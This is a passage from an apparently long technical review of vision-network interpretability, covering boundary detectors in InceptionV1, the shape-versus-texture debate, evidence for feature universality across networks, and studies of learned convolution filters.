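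The weights from high-low frequency detectors are positive along a vertical line and nearly the same whether the detector responds most to fine texture on the left or on the right. Suppose one detector outputs 24 for fine texture on the left and 0 for the reverse, and its mirror image does the opposite. A unit that adds the two outputs gets 24 either way. Complex Gabor units are insensitive to the polarity of brightness edges in the same way. Martin's disc comparison is also insensitive to polarity, because swapping $g$ and $h$ leaves the result unchanged.

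*A Canonical Laminar Neocortical Circuit* describes the same property in the visual cortex, where boundary signals pool opposite polarities from complex cells onward. Pooling lets these signals link parts of an outline that are lighter than the background with parts that are darker. The drawback is that the output of a unit like 345 does not indicate which side the object is on.

Unit 345's texture cue is narrower than the one Martin's team used. The inputs to high-low frequency detectors mostly ignore orientation, so vertical stripes beside horizontal stripes of the same width should produce little response, whereas the texton histograms of the two regions would differ greatly. A few conv2d2 units respond to different textures on different sides and may cover some of these cases.

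Negative weights also help detect boundaries. High-low frequency detectors excite unit 314, a double-boundary detector, where a boundary should be and inhibit it where the object should continue unbroken.

Schubert's team ranked the mixed3b units by the overall size of their weights from high-low frequency detectors, to see where these detectors have the most influence. Eight of the top 20 units take part in some kind of boundary detection. The detectors also feed units for bumps, divots, lines, curves and textures. The ranking measures connection strength, so it doesn't show how much worse a boundary unit would perform without the detectors.

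Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, found similar units in AlexNet while testing whether the network has units that prefer blurred shapes, as some neurons in the monkey's visual area V4 do. They showed the network 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur, then searched photographs for the patches that excited each unit most. They estimated that 36 of the 256 units in the second convolutional layer (14%) mainly detect boundaries between sharp and blurred regions.

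That count is subjective because they judged the patches by eye. Testing with the shapes alone would have missed most of these units, because blurring a whole shape can raise the response on one side of the receptive field and lower it on the other. Entezari and Bair note that blurred backgrounds are common in ImageNet categories such as birds and insects, and they predict that the visual cortex has such units too. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* notes that the visual cortex is already known to have neurons that respond to boundaries defined by contrast.

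### Hatching, stripes and fur

A texture unit detects the texture that fills a region, while a boundary unit detects a change between neighboring regions. If a texture unit adds 4 for each side of its receptive field that the texture covers, it outputs 8 when the texture covers both sides and 4 when it covers only one. A boundary unit should respond most when the texture covers only one side and hardly at all when it covers both.

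Texture units appear as early as conv2d1, which has hatch detectors. This layer can combine filters for two orientations at the same position. For example, a unit with weights of 1 and a bias of −10 outputs 10 when two filters both output 10, and 0 when only one of them does. Such a unit would respond to crossing lines but not to a single set of stripes. The texture units in conv2d2 are more varied and include detectors for stripes and for coarse and fine textures.

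The oriented fur detectors in mixed3b combine several of mixed3a's fur precursors, arranged to detect hairs that converge in a particular way, as at a parting. These units fall between boundary and texture units because they require different patterns in different places, as a boundary unit does, but both sides of a parting belong to the same animal. Olah's team thought that fur detectors were probably specific to ImageNet, which has many categories of dog.

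### Is boundary detection the goal of early vision?

Olah's team sometimes found it useful to ask what the "goal" of early vision is. They reasoned that gradient descent creates a feature only if later features can use it, so one can ask which later features led to the earlier ones. They suggested that boundary detectors are the goal of the high-low frequency detectors.

This claim is reasonable for one family. It fits the weights, although the detectors also feed other units and continue to help with boundaries in mixed4a and beyond. It would leave out a great deal if applied to the first five layers as a whole. Fur, colored spots and crude heads are not boundaries, and a classifier can use them directly as evidence for a category.

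The premise is also too strong, because Chowers and Weiss's first-layer filters developed similar frequency preferences even when trained on random labels. A direct test would be to stop boundary detectors from forming during training and see whether high-low frequency detectors still appear.

### Do ImageNet classifiers rely on texture?

If a network detects boundaries, one might expect it to recognize objects by their shape. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and five colleagues reported that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks favor texture instead. They used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of an airplane with the texture of a clock. People mostly chose the shape and the networks mostly chose the texture. The standard score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

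$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. A ResNet-50 chooses texture in about 77% of such answers.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected that the texture had an unfair advantage because it covered the background as well as the object. The texture also contained fragments of outlines, and the human participants had answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them toward shape.

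Burgert's team removed one cue at a time instead. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories and tested 20 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. To disrupt shape, they cut the images into a grid and shuffled the pieces. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

| Viewer | Shuffled, 3×3 grid | Shuffled, 6×6 grid | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
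|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The pieces in the 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. In InceptionV1, which they did not test, the receptive fields of most conv2d2 units would fit inside one piece, while those of many mixed3b units would not. "Local shape" in this sense therefore includes much of what curve and boundary detectors respond to.

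However, shuffling was the stronger treatment. By the team's measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while 6×6 shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates new straight edges between the pieces, which could mislead a network that detects boundaries. The results show that a ResNet-50 can manage with much less texture, but not that shape matters three times as much. The balance between shape and texture also depends on the training data, since networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy when Burgert's team smoothed the texture.

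Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also found that many of the 2019 images were hard to recognize and that people often disagreed about which texture they contained. The score also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same 0.8 as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. A higher score can therefore mean that a network has become worse at texture rather than better at shape. The same may be true of the rise in shape choices that Kihara's team found after training with event recordings.

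Kim's team built a set of 6,000 images that show either a shape or a texture, never both in conflict. They measured how high the correct category ranked among all of a network's answers. On this test, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost even. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those more sensitive to shape tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, as did those more sensitive to texture.

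The 0.49 does not overturn the 2019 result, because the two tests measure different things. Kim's team tested whether a network can use each cue alone, on categories deliberately chosen for an easily recognizable shape or texture, while the older test measures which cue the network follows when the two conflict. The team also judged its benchmark partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method, which is weak validation if those expectations are wrong.

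As of 2026, the evidence contradicts the strong claim that ImageNet classifiers ignore shape, but it does not settle how much they depend on each cue in ordinary photographs. InceptionV1's early layers suggest one reason this is hard to determine. Unit 345 uses a change in texture to find an outline, so smoothing away fine texture also removes some of the network's information about shape.

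## Whether the same families appear in other networks

Unit 345 is part of InceptionV1. If other networks detect outlines with entirely different units, we can learn little about them by studying unit 345's circuit. Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim they called universality.

The strong form of the claim is that whole families, and the weights that build them, recur across networks, so one catalog could serve for all vision networks. The weak form covers only the first layer, where researchers widely accept that networks trained on photographs learn Gabor filters. Some later families may also recur while others don't. Olah's team wrote that if the strong form is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year.

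The team called its evidence "anecdotal". They found both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV1. They also saw such low-level families in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet.

Curve detectors in many networks also show combing, a slight extra response to short lines at right angles to the curve. Nobody expected combing, so it is better evidence that the same family appears across networks than a shared preference for curves is. But combing is easiest to see in feature visualizations, so the visualization method could contribute to the resemblance.

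Olah's team also said that a proper demonstration would require researchers to characterize several features carefully and show that these features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many networks. Researchers would then have to find the same pattern of weights between those features over several layers.

### How to match units between networks

The usual method shows the same images to two networks and correlates the outputs of their units:

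$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\frac{(a_{i,n}-\mu_i)(b_{j,n}-\nu_j)}{\sigma_i\,\tau_j}$$

Here $a_{i,n}$ and $b_{j,n}$ are the outputs of unit $i$ in one network and unit $j$ in the other at image position $n$. Their means are $\mu_i$ and $\nu_j$, and their standard deviations are $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_j$. A unit that always outputs twice as much as its counterpart still has a correlation of 1 with it.

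Two neurons can correlate strongly even though they detect different things. Olah's team gave the example of a fur detector and a dog-body detector.

A low correlation can also be misleading, as in the SVCCA example with $a+b$ and $a-b$. Suppose one network has two Gabor filters whose phases differ by 90 degrees, and another has a filter with a phase halfway between theirs. Over gratings of every phase, and ignoring the ReLU, the third filter has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of the other two, but a weighted sum of those two reproduces it exactly.

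Both networks have the same family but different members of it. Orientation, size and hue vary continuously, so two networks can easily divide a family differently.

Comparing whole layers avoids this problem but, as with SVCCA, ignores what single units respond to. Procrustes distance, for example, is the difference that remains after rotating one layer's activity to fit the other's as closely as possible. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) applied a random rotation to AlexNet's first-layer filters, which made each new filter a mixture of the old ones. Before the ReLU, the rotated layer still has a Procrustes distance of zero from the original. Two layers can therefore match perfectly even if only one contains recognizable edge detectors.

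The rule for pairing units also affects the result. If each unit is paired with its most correlated unit in the other layer, a wide layer seems similar to almost any other layer. Suppose layers X and Y have three units each, all six uncorrelated, and layer Z has a copy of all six. X and Y score 0 with each other, but both score 1 with Z. Khosla and Williams instead let a unit divide its match among several partners, while requiring every unit in a layer to receive the same total. X then scores 0.5 with Z, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in X. With this measure, they found that single units match above chance even in deep layers.

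### Four networks with different random starts

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting values. The networks followed AlexNet's design but without its division into halves, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The team correlated the networks' units over the whole ImageNet validation set and matched each unit with the one it correlated with most strongly in another network.

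| Convolutional layer | Units | Share with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The team repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

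When Li's team matched units one to one between networks, some matches became much worse. They suspect that networks use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, the sixth has to be paired with an almost unrelated unit.

They then predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. First-layer units needed an average of 4.7 units from the other network, and the penalty raised the error from 0.170 to 0.235. Second-layer units needed 2.5, and the error rose only from 0.372 to 0.392. Predictions for the later layers were poor even without the penalty, and the team drew no strong conclusions about those layers.

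The first two layers therefore contain some units that recur individually and others that recur only as small groups, as in the example with three phases. Even when networks share the same design, data and training method, about one first-layer unit in six has no close counterpart, so the weak form of universality is more plausible for families than for individual filters. The 63% in the third layer is harder to interpret, because correlation alone is not enough to tell whether a family is missing or just has different members.

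### Models trained for different tasks

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid and three colleagues compared eight models with different designs and goals. Three were ResNet-50s, one trained on category labels, one on captions and one without labels. Two were vision transformers trained without labels, and three were image generators. Most generators cannot take a photograph as input, so the team had them produce 1,600 images, recorded their units' activations as they did so, and then showed the images to the other models.

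The team compared units from all layers and kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. They then looked for generator units that had such a partner in every other model. A comparison typically produced about 50 shared concepts, including contours, shading, the color red and parts of animals.

This result supports universality for some simple features, but 50 concepts are few for models with thousands of units. The team also did not compare the weights that build these features. Matching units by correlation produced at least one doubtful pair. In a picture of a dog with no visible tongue, paired units in two models responded where the tongue would normally be.

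Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used a stricter rule that counted two units as a match only if each was the other's best match. They compared image generators with vision transformers on 50,000 generated images, using models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Untrained networks produced very few matches, so the matching rule alone does not explain the result.

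The number of matched units grew roughly as the number of units to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many units give about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the most useful features get their own units, which recur across models, and that networks represent the rest through superposition, using combinations of units that differ between networks.

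The matched units were spread over many depths and were not consistently concentrated in the early layers, even though edges and colors seem likely to have their own units because they help with almost any image. The shrinking share is also evidence against the strongest form of universality, at least for single units in transformers.

### A first layer that cuts the image into patches

Vision transformers are a useful test of universality because their first layer differs so much from InceptionV1's. A vision transformer's first layer cuts the image into separate squares, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and applies the same filters to each. InceptionV1's first filters move two pixels at a time, so the areas they cover overlap and a small pattern usually falls within at least one of them.

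In a grid of 16-pixel patches, a corner that takes up 8×8 pixels fits inside one patch at 9 of the 16 possible horizontal offsets and 9 of the 16 vertical ones, or 81 of 256 positions (32%). At all other positions, the grid splits the corner between patches.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a first-layer feature that detects L-shaped corners when they line up with the patch grid but misses the same corner when the grid splits it. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. They labelled 6,600 features by hand across all layers of three transformers.

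The second layer of one transformer trained on category labels contains curve features. Tuning curves, measured as Cammarata's team had done for InceptionV1, showed that each feature responded to curves at a particular angle and that together the features covered every angle. Curve detection therefore does not require InceptionV1's overlapping filters, although it may take another layer to combine information from neighboring patches.

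These curve features are directions in the layer's activity rather than single units. In every layer, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated such features easier to interpret than individual units. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that two families of vision transformers match better if the comparison allows rotations. A search for matching units could therefore miss curve detection in a transformer.

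*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared directions by training one autoencoder on three transformers at once: DINOv2, which learns without labels; SigLIP, which learns from images and captions; and an ImageNet classifier. At each step, the autoencoder converts one model's activity into 6,144 features and uses them to reconstruct the activity of all three, so features that the models share help most.

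The shared features included yellow, blue, curves and crosses. To measure how evenly a feature was active across the models, the team computed

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of the feature's activations. $H$ is 1 if all three models activate the feature equally often and 0.63 if only two do. More than 1,000 features were at the maximum, and a second group clustered around 0.6. Equal frequency does not mean that the models respond to the same patches, so the team also counted joint activations. For roughly the 100 most important features, 50% to 80% of activations occurred in all three models at once.

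A few features were active only in DINOv2, including some for lines that converge toward a vanishing point. DINOv2 also responded more strongly to large curves than the other two did.

This is limited evidence about early vision because Thasarathan's team used only the models' final layers. The results show that information about curves and colors survives to the end of the network, but not that the early layers contain the same detectors. The training method also favors shared features. Only 23% to 38% of these features, depending on the model, had a close counterpart in an autoencoder trained on that model alone.

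### Shared photographs or shared training methods

Networks may share the same families because they learn from similar photographs by similar methods, rather than because good vision requires them. *Rosetta Neurons* concludes that some concepts are inherent in the natural world. But six of its eight models had learned from ImageNet, so the matches could instead reflect what people photograph for the internet and how they frame it. Training on Places changes the categories and subjects, but the images are still photographs.

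To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one ingredient at a time.

| What changes | Edge filters in the first layer | Curve detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting values | Most AlexNet units have a close partner (Li and colleagues) | Form repeatedly in plain networks (Olah and colleagues) |
| Architecture | Common to many convolutional designs | Present in several convolutional designs and a vision transformer |
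| Labels | Frequency preferences are similar even with random labels (Chowers and Weiss) | Present in networks trained on scene categories, though the photographs also differ |
| Image statistics | Localized filters give way to waves on Gaussian images (Ingrosso and Goldt) | Apparently untested |
| Learning method | Sparse coding also produces them (Olshausen and Field) | Animals have curve-selective cells, but no one has matched them to units one by one |

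For edge filters, the results from sparse coding and Gaussian images favor the images over the training method as the explanation.

Harris's experiment with shuffled color channels showed that labels matter more for color. But labels are not the main reason that whole layers resemble one another. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) cites a comparison in which networks trained with and without labels had very similar intermediate layers and differed only in the final ones.

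*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes instead that hard tasks push networks toward the same solution. It cites large comparisons in which the early layers of different networks tend to match each other and single units match above chance. Those results fit this theory and an explanation based on shared photographs equally well. Training one network design on the same photographs with easier and harder sets of categories would help distinguish the two explanations, because only the theory predicts more matching units for harder tasks.

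The most informative missing experiment on curve detectors would be to train InceptionV1 on artificial scenes with only straight outlines, then test it with drawn curves. If curve detectors still appeared in mixed3b in the usual ten orientations, the architecture or training method would have to be the cause. If only line and corner detectors formed, curve detectors would depend on the curved objects in ordinary photographs.

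## Statistics of learned filters across many trained models, from 2022

From 2022, researchers used programs to look for patterns that recur across the publicly available weights of many trained networks. This approach can compare hundreds of networks, which would take too long if units were sorted by hand. It also doesn't require running every network on the same images, as matching units by their responses does.

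Most of these studies treat each grid of weights connecting one unit to one input as a separate filter, and pool the grids. A layer like InceptionV1's conv2d2, with 192 units and 64 inputs, would contribute 192 × 64 = 12,288 grids. Pooling makes networks of different sizes comparable, but it discards information about which input each grid belongs to. Olah's team relied on that information to work out what a unit detects.

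### A database of 1.46 billion grids

*CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) contains 1,464,797,156 filters, all 3×3, from 21,436 layers of 647 trained models. The models were trained on 71 datasets for 11 tasks, including classification, segmentation and image generation. More than half of the models (355) were ImageNet classifiers.

To compare only the shapes of the grids, Gavrikov and Keuper divided each grid by its largest absolute weight. Principal component analysis then gave nine basic patterns, and each grid equals the average grid plus a weighted sum of these patterns. The weight of pattern $i$ in a grid is its coefficient. For two sets of grids, let $P_i$ and $Q_i$ be the histograms of that coefficient, each with 70 bins. The drift between the sets is

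$$D = \sum_i \hat a_i \sum_x \big(P_i(x)-Q_i(x)\big)\log\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)}$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the share of the variance that pattern $i$ accounts for and $x$ runs over the bins. Identical histograms give zero. As a simplified example with two bins, suppose that half of one model's coefficients for a pattern are positive, against three quarters of another's. The inner sum is 0.27. If the pattern accounts for 60% of the variance and the other histograms match, the drift is 0.16.

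The measure treats each pattern separately, so it can miss differences in how patterns combine. Suppose one pattern is a change in brightness from left to right and another is a change from top to bottom. One set of grids has coefficients (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for these patterns, and another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two sets detect edges along opposite diagonals, but in both sets each pattern's coefficient is 1 for half the grids and −1 for the other half, so the drift is zero.

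### Where the models differed

Models for most tasks had similar distributions, partly because many models for tasks other than classification contain a classifier as their main component. The clearest exceptions were the discriminators of image generators, which learn to tell generated images from real ones. Their grids looked almost random.

The subject of the training images also made little difference to the filters. Models trained on medical images were an exception, but they had many layers in which most weights were close to zero. Models trained on computer-generated fractals also differed somewhat, though they did not have many such layers. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that the size and variety of a dataset matter more for pretraining than what its images show.

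Drift was greater between layers that were farther apart, and the last 10% of layers were the most distinctive. Classifiers differed from one another most in their first and last layers. Object-detection models differed mainly in the first 10% of their layers, and face-detection models in the first 40%.

The differences in early layers seem to contradict the common view that all vision networks start with the same filters, but the database includes only 3×3 grids, so it has no first layers like InceptionV1's, which uses 7×7 filters. A first layer with 64 units and three color inputs has only 192 grids, so its 70-bin histograms are noisy, and noise raises the drift. This could explain some of the difference in shallow networks, where the first tenth of the network may be a single layer.

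Gavrikov and Keuper say their result challenges the usual advice to freeze a classifier's early layers when adapting it to new images. However, Yosinski's team had transferred frozen first layers between sets of categories with almost no loss of accuracy, so filters can differ statistically and still be about equally useful.

### Degenerate layers, random seeds and training

Many public models contained layers that Gavrikov and Keuper call degenerate, because the grids are nearly all zero, nearly all alike or nearly random. To find the last two kinds, they calculated

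$$H = -\sum_i \hat a_i\log_{10}\hat a_i$$

from the variance shares within a layer. $H$ is 0 if every grid is a scaled copy of one pattern, and about 0.95 if all nine patterns contribute equally, as in a large random layer. It averaged 0.75 in early layers and fell to 0.5 in late ones. In about a tenth of all layers, more than half of the grids were close to zero.

Networks much larger than their task required had more of these near-zero grids and less variety. Models trained to resist deliberately altered images had almost no near-zero grids in their deeper layers, and their grids were more varied. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the drift between models to degenerate layers, but their own check supports this only weakly. They found no clear correlation between a group's share of degenerate layers and its drift, and they suspect that their thresholds for identifying such layers were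 poor.

They also retrained networks on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. The drift between copies of ResNet-9 stayed below 0.00053, while for MobileNetV2 it reached 0.026, about 50 times as much. They suggested that the skip connections in ResNets make training more predictable, but did not test this. Both figures are small compared with the average drift between pairs of models in the database, which was 0.90 for the first pattern alone. The overall mix of grids is therefore highly reproducible, although Li's team found that about one in six first-layer units had no close partner in a retrained network.

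Another experiment took snapshots of a ResNet-9 every ten epochs during training. All nine coefficients started with bell-shaped distributions. The spread stayed about the same for the major patterns and shrank for the minor ones, so training made the grids less varied more by suppressing some patterns than by strengthening others. The snapshots are too far apart to show the first few hundred updates, when Frankle's team saw the fastest changes.

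### The same spatial patterns in every layer after the first

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, studied the basic spatial patterns in learned filters. They trained VGG-11, which has eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet, using 7×7 filters to make the patterns easier to see. For each layer, they computed the covariance between the weights at every pair of filter positions, averaged over all inputs and units. The eigenvectors of this covariance matrix are the layer's basic patterns, and the eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer uses each one.

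From the second layer on, the eigenvectors were nearly the same in every layer, apart from growing slightly wider with depth. The layers differed mainly in their eigenvalues. The first layer had a different set. Guth and Ménard then varied the training:

| Change | Effect on the patterns after the first layer |
|---|---|
| Grids of 3×3 or 5×5 instead of 7×7 | Recognizably the same patterns |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, all at 32×32 pixels | The same patterns, slightly noisier |
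| Random labels on ImageNet | The same patterns, slightly distorted |

The result with random labels means that these patterns hardly depend on the categories. Chowers and Weiss had found the same for the frequency preferences of the first layer, and this result extends their finding to later layers.

Some of this agreement is a mathematical consequence of symmetry. Take a row of three weights, and suppose that mirror images are equally common among the learned rows. Their covariance matrix then has the form

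$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b & c\\ b & d & b\\ c & b & a\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix} = (a-c)\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edge pattern −1, 0, 1 is an eigenvector for any values of the four numbers. The other two eigenvectors must be symmetric, and a single number determines both. Photographs and their mirror images look about equally natural, so networks trained on very different photographs should share much of this set. Agreement between networks is more informative for 7×7 grids, where symmetry allows more differences.

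Like the energy profiles in Chowers and Weiss's work, shared eigenvectors do not mean that individual filters are the same.

Guth and Ménard also built a simplified network that uses these patterns as fixed spatial filters and learns only how to combine channels. It recovered most of the original performance. But they cite a 2022 study by George Cazenavette and colleagues in which networks did about as well with spatial filters frozen at random values. So the simplified network's success shows that much of the learning can happen in how channels are combined, but not that these patterns are necessary.

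### Clusters in depthwise filters

Depthwise-separable networks are easier to study because they divide convolution into two steps. The depthwise step applies one grid to each input map separately, and the pointwise step, a 1×1 convolution, mixes the results. With 96 inputs, 96 outputs and 7×7 grids, a standard layer has 451,584 weights. The two steps together have 4,704 + 9,216 = 13,920, and all the spatial filtering is in the 96 depthwise grids.

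*Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) found that these grids have recognizable shapes even in the deepest layers, whereas individual grids in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet looked patternless. This is compatible with the clean eigenvectors that Guth and Ménard found in VGG, because an individual grid can be an irregular mixture of regular patterns.

To sort the grids, Babaiee's team trained an autoencoder on over a million grids of each size, 5×5 and 7×7, to compress each grid into a single number and reconstruct it. Varying this number produced a series of typical shapes, which the team divided into about ten clusters and named by eye. Most resembled a difference of Gaussians (a narrow bell curve minus a wider one, which gives a center-surround filter) or its derivatives, which detect edges and lines. Others were cross-shaped, which the team could not explain.

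A 7×7 grid counted as classified if its cosine similarity to a reconstructed shape exceeded 0.7.

| Model | Share of 7×7 grids classified |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 82.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 80.7% |
| MogaNet Small | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 56.6% |

Chance cannot explain these percentages. If the weights were independent random numbers, a 7×7 grid would have about a one in 100 million chance of matching a given shape this closely. A 3×3 grid, with only nine weights, would have about a 1.8% chance, so ten shapes could match up to 18% of random grids. The autoencoder also worked poorly on 3×3 grids, so the team had to cluster them with a simpler method.

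The mix of shapes varied with depth. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, center-surround shapes dominated the early layers, while crosses became more common later, and almost all of the most common shapes in the last layer were crosses. The mix also depended on the network's design. EfficientNet-B4 had off-center squares in one layer, and they appeared there again when the team retrained the network with two new random seeds.

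These clusters provide little information about Gabor filters in the first layer, because the team left that layer out. It is a standard convolution, and researchers already knew that it learns such filters.

### The master key filters hypothesis

A year later, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, proposed that some sets of filters are general for visual data, and that depthwise filters tend to converge to them whatever the dataset, task or architecture. They divided ImageNet into man-made and natural objects and trained a ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made half. They then copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest of the network on the natural half.

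| Depthwise grids in the new network | Accuracy on natural objects |
|---|---|
| Trained normally | 86.9% |
| Copied to the same layers | 86.9% |
| Copied and shuffled across layers | 86.2% |
| First three layers' grids repeated throughout | 86.9% |

Yosinski's team had lost accuracy when they copied deeper layers, but they copied whole filters, including the weights that combine channels. In this experiment, the new network could learn its own combinations. Newer training methods also seem to help, because a standard ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy with all 49 copied layers frozen.

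The results with small datasets fit the hypothesis less well. The team trained a smaller ConvNeXt on photographs of cat and dog breeds, using frozen depthwise grids from seven sources.

| Source of the grids | Training images in the source | Accuracy on pets |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 50,000 | 63.9% |
| Food | 75,000 | 61.9% |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 5,000 | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 56.8% |
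| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 56.0% |
| The pet photographs themselves | 4,000 | 52.4% |
| Flowers | 2,000 | 45.2% |

Grids from sketches worked better than grids from the pet photographs, so useful spatial filters need not come from similar images. Babaiee and colleagues emphasize that larger datasets supply better filters. This is true of most pairs of datasets, but ImageNet, by far the largest, comes fifth in this table. The results span almost 19 points, so the networks had not all converged to equally good filters.

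Copying only the pointwise weights lowered accuracy, even when they came from a network trained on the same dataset. The drop within a single dataset suggests that freezing these weights makes the rest of the network harder to train, so the team does not conclude that the pointwise weights are the specialized part.

### Eight filters with formulas

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced the set to eight filter shapes. They started with many candidates, replaced every filter grid in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with a scaled and shifted copy of the closest candidate, and repeatedly removed the candidate that mattered least for accuracy. Accuracy stayed stable until eight were left.

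Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, then described the eight shapes with formulas from scale-space theory, which derives suitable filters for a vision system from assumptions about symmetry. If $T(m,n)$ is a version of the Gaussian for a grid of pixels, two of the formulas are

$$\tfrac12\big[T(m+1,n)-T(m-1,n)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad T(m+1,n)-T(m,n)$$

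Both detect a change in the horizontal direction, but the second is half a pixel off center. The full set has two centered edge filters, four off-center ones, a blob and a sharpening filter. All are narrow, with fitted Gaussian widths between about 0.5 and 1.1 pixels.

The team tested the formulas in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny on ImageNet.

| Depthwise grids | Top-one accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned normally | 82.79% |
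| Eight formula filters, swapped in without retraining | 65.70% |
| Eight extracted filters, frozen during training | 82.70% |
| Eight formula filters, frozen during training | 82.55% |
| Eight formula filters with adjustable widths | 82.61% |

The drop to 65.70% shows that the formulas are not exact substitutes, and five other ways of fitting them did worse. Almost all of the drop disappeared once the other weights could adapt. The retrained networks still had some help from earlier training, because Lindeberg and colleagues used a fully trained model to choose which of the eight shapes to put in each position, and started the other weights from a pretrained one. A control with random frozen grids would show how much of the 82.55% depends on the eight shapes.

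### What this means for neuron families

In the network with adjustable widths, 4,176 of the 6,624 depthwise grids (63%) were blobs, which mostly blur their input. A list of such shapes is not enough to sort the network's units into curves, fur and boundaries. The depthwise grids contain about 325,000 of the network's 28 million weights, a little over 1%. Most of the other weights combine channels, so similar spatial shapes at every depth suggest that layers differ mainly in which channels they combine.

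A grid of weights with −1, 0, 1 in every row detects a brightness edge when its input is pixels. In InceptionV1, for example, grids of roughly this form also connect fine-texture units to high-low frequency detectors. The units belong to different families because their inputs differ, even though the spatial patterns are almost the same.

Combining channels can also create shapes that are missing from the basic set. Subtracting one off-center edge filter from its neighbor gives

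$$\big[h(m+1)-h(m)\big]-\big[h(m)-h(m-1)\big] = h(m+1)-2h(m)+h(m-1)$$

which detects lines. Adding horizontal and vertical edge filters in the right proportions gives an edge filter at any angle. A network could therefore have a full family of oriented units although all its spatial grids line up with the image's axes. Lindeberg and colleagues note that this holds only loosely, because each depthwise grid filters a different map, while the formulas assume that all of them filter the same one.

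*Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) describes a similar regularity in the standard networks VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50. The grids within one unit are often roughly scaled copies of a single spatial pattern, or "blueprint". A high-low frequency detector fits that description if the scale can be negative, but a curve detector does not, because its grids for differently angled edges have their largest weights in different places.

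Shared spatial grids are thus weak evidence for the strong form of universality, which requires the same combinations of channels to recur. To compare these combinations, Guth and Ménard rotate one network's activity to match the other's, as in Procrustes distance, then apply the same rotation to the weights of the next layer. They report that channel weights are also similar between networks trained on different datasets of natural images, well beyond the first few layers, though less so than the spatial patterns. But the rotation mixes units, so this comparison cannot show whether both networks contain, for example, a line detector that feeds a curve detector.

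## Sparse autoencoders and what the families are made of, from 2024

A network could in principle store features in mixtures of units, and a catalog with one entry per unit would miss those features. Doubts about interpreting single units predate the catalog. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and others found in 2013 that single units in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. Later teams, including Olah's, found units that respond to unrelated things.

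### Features hidden in mixtures of units

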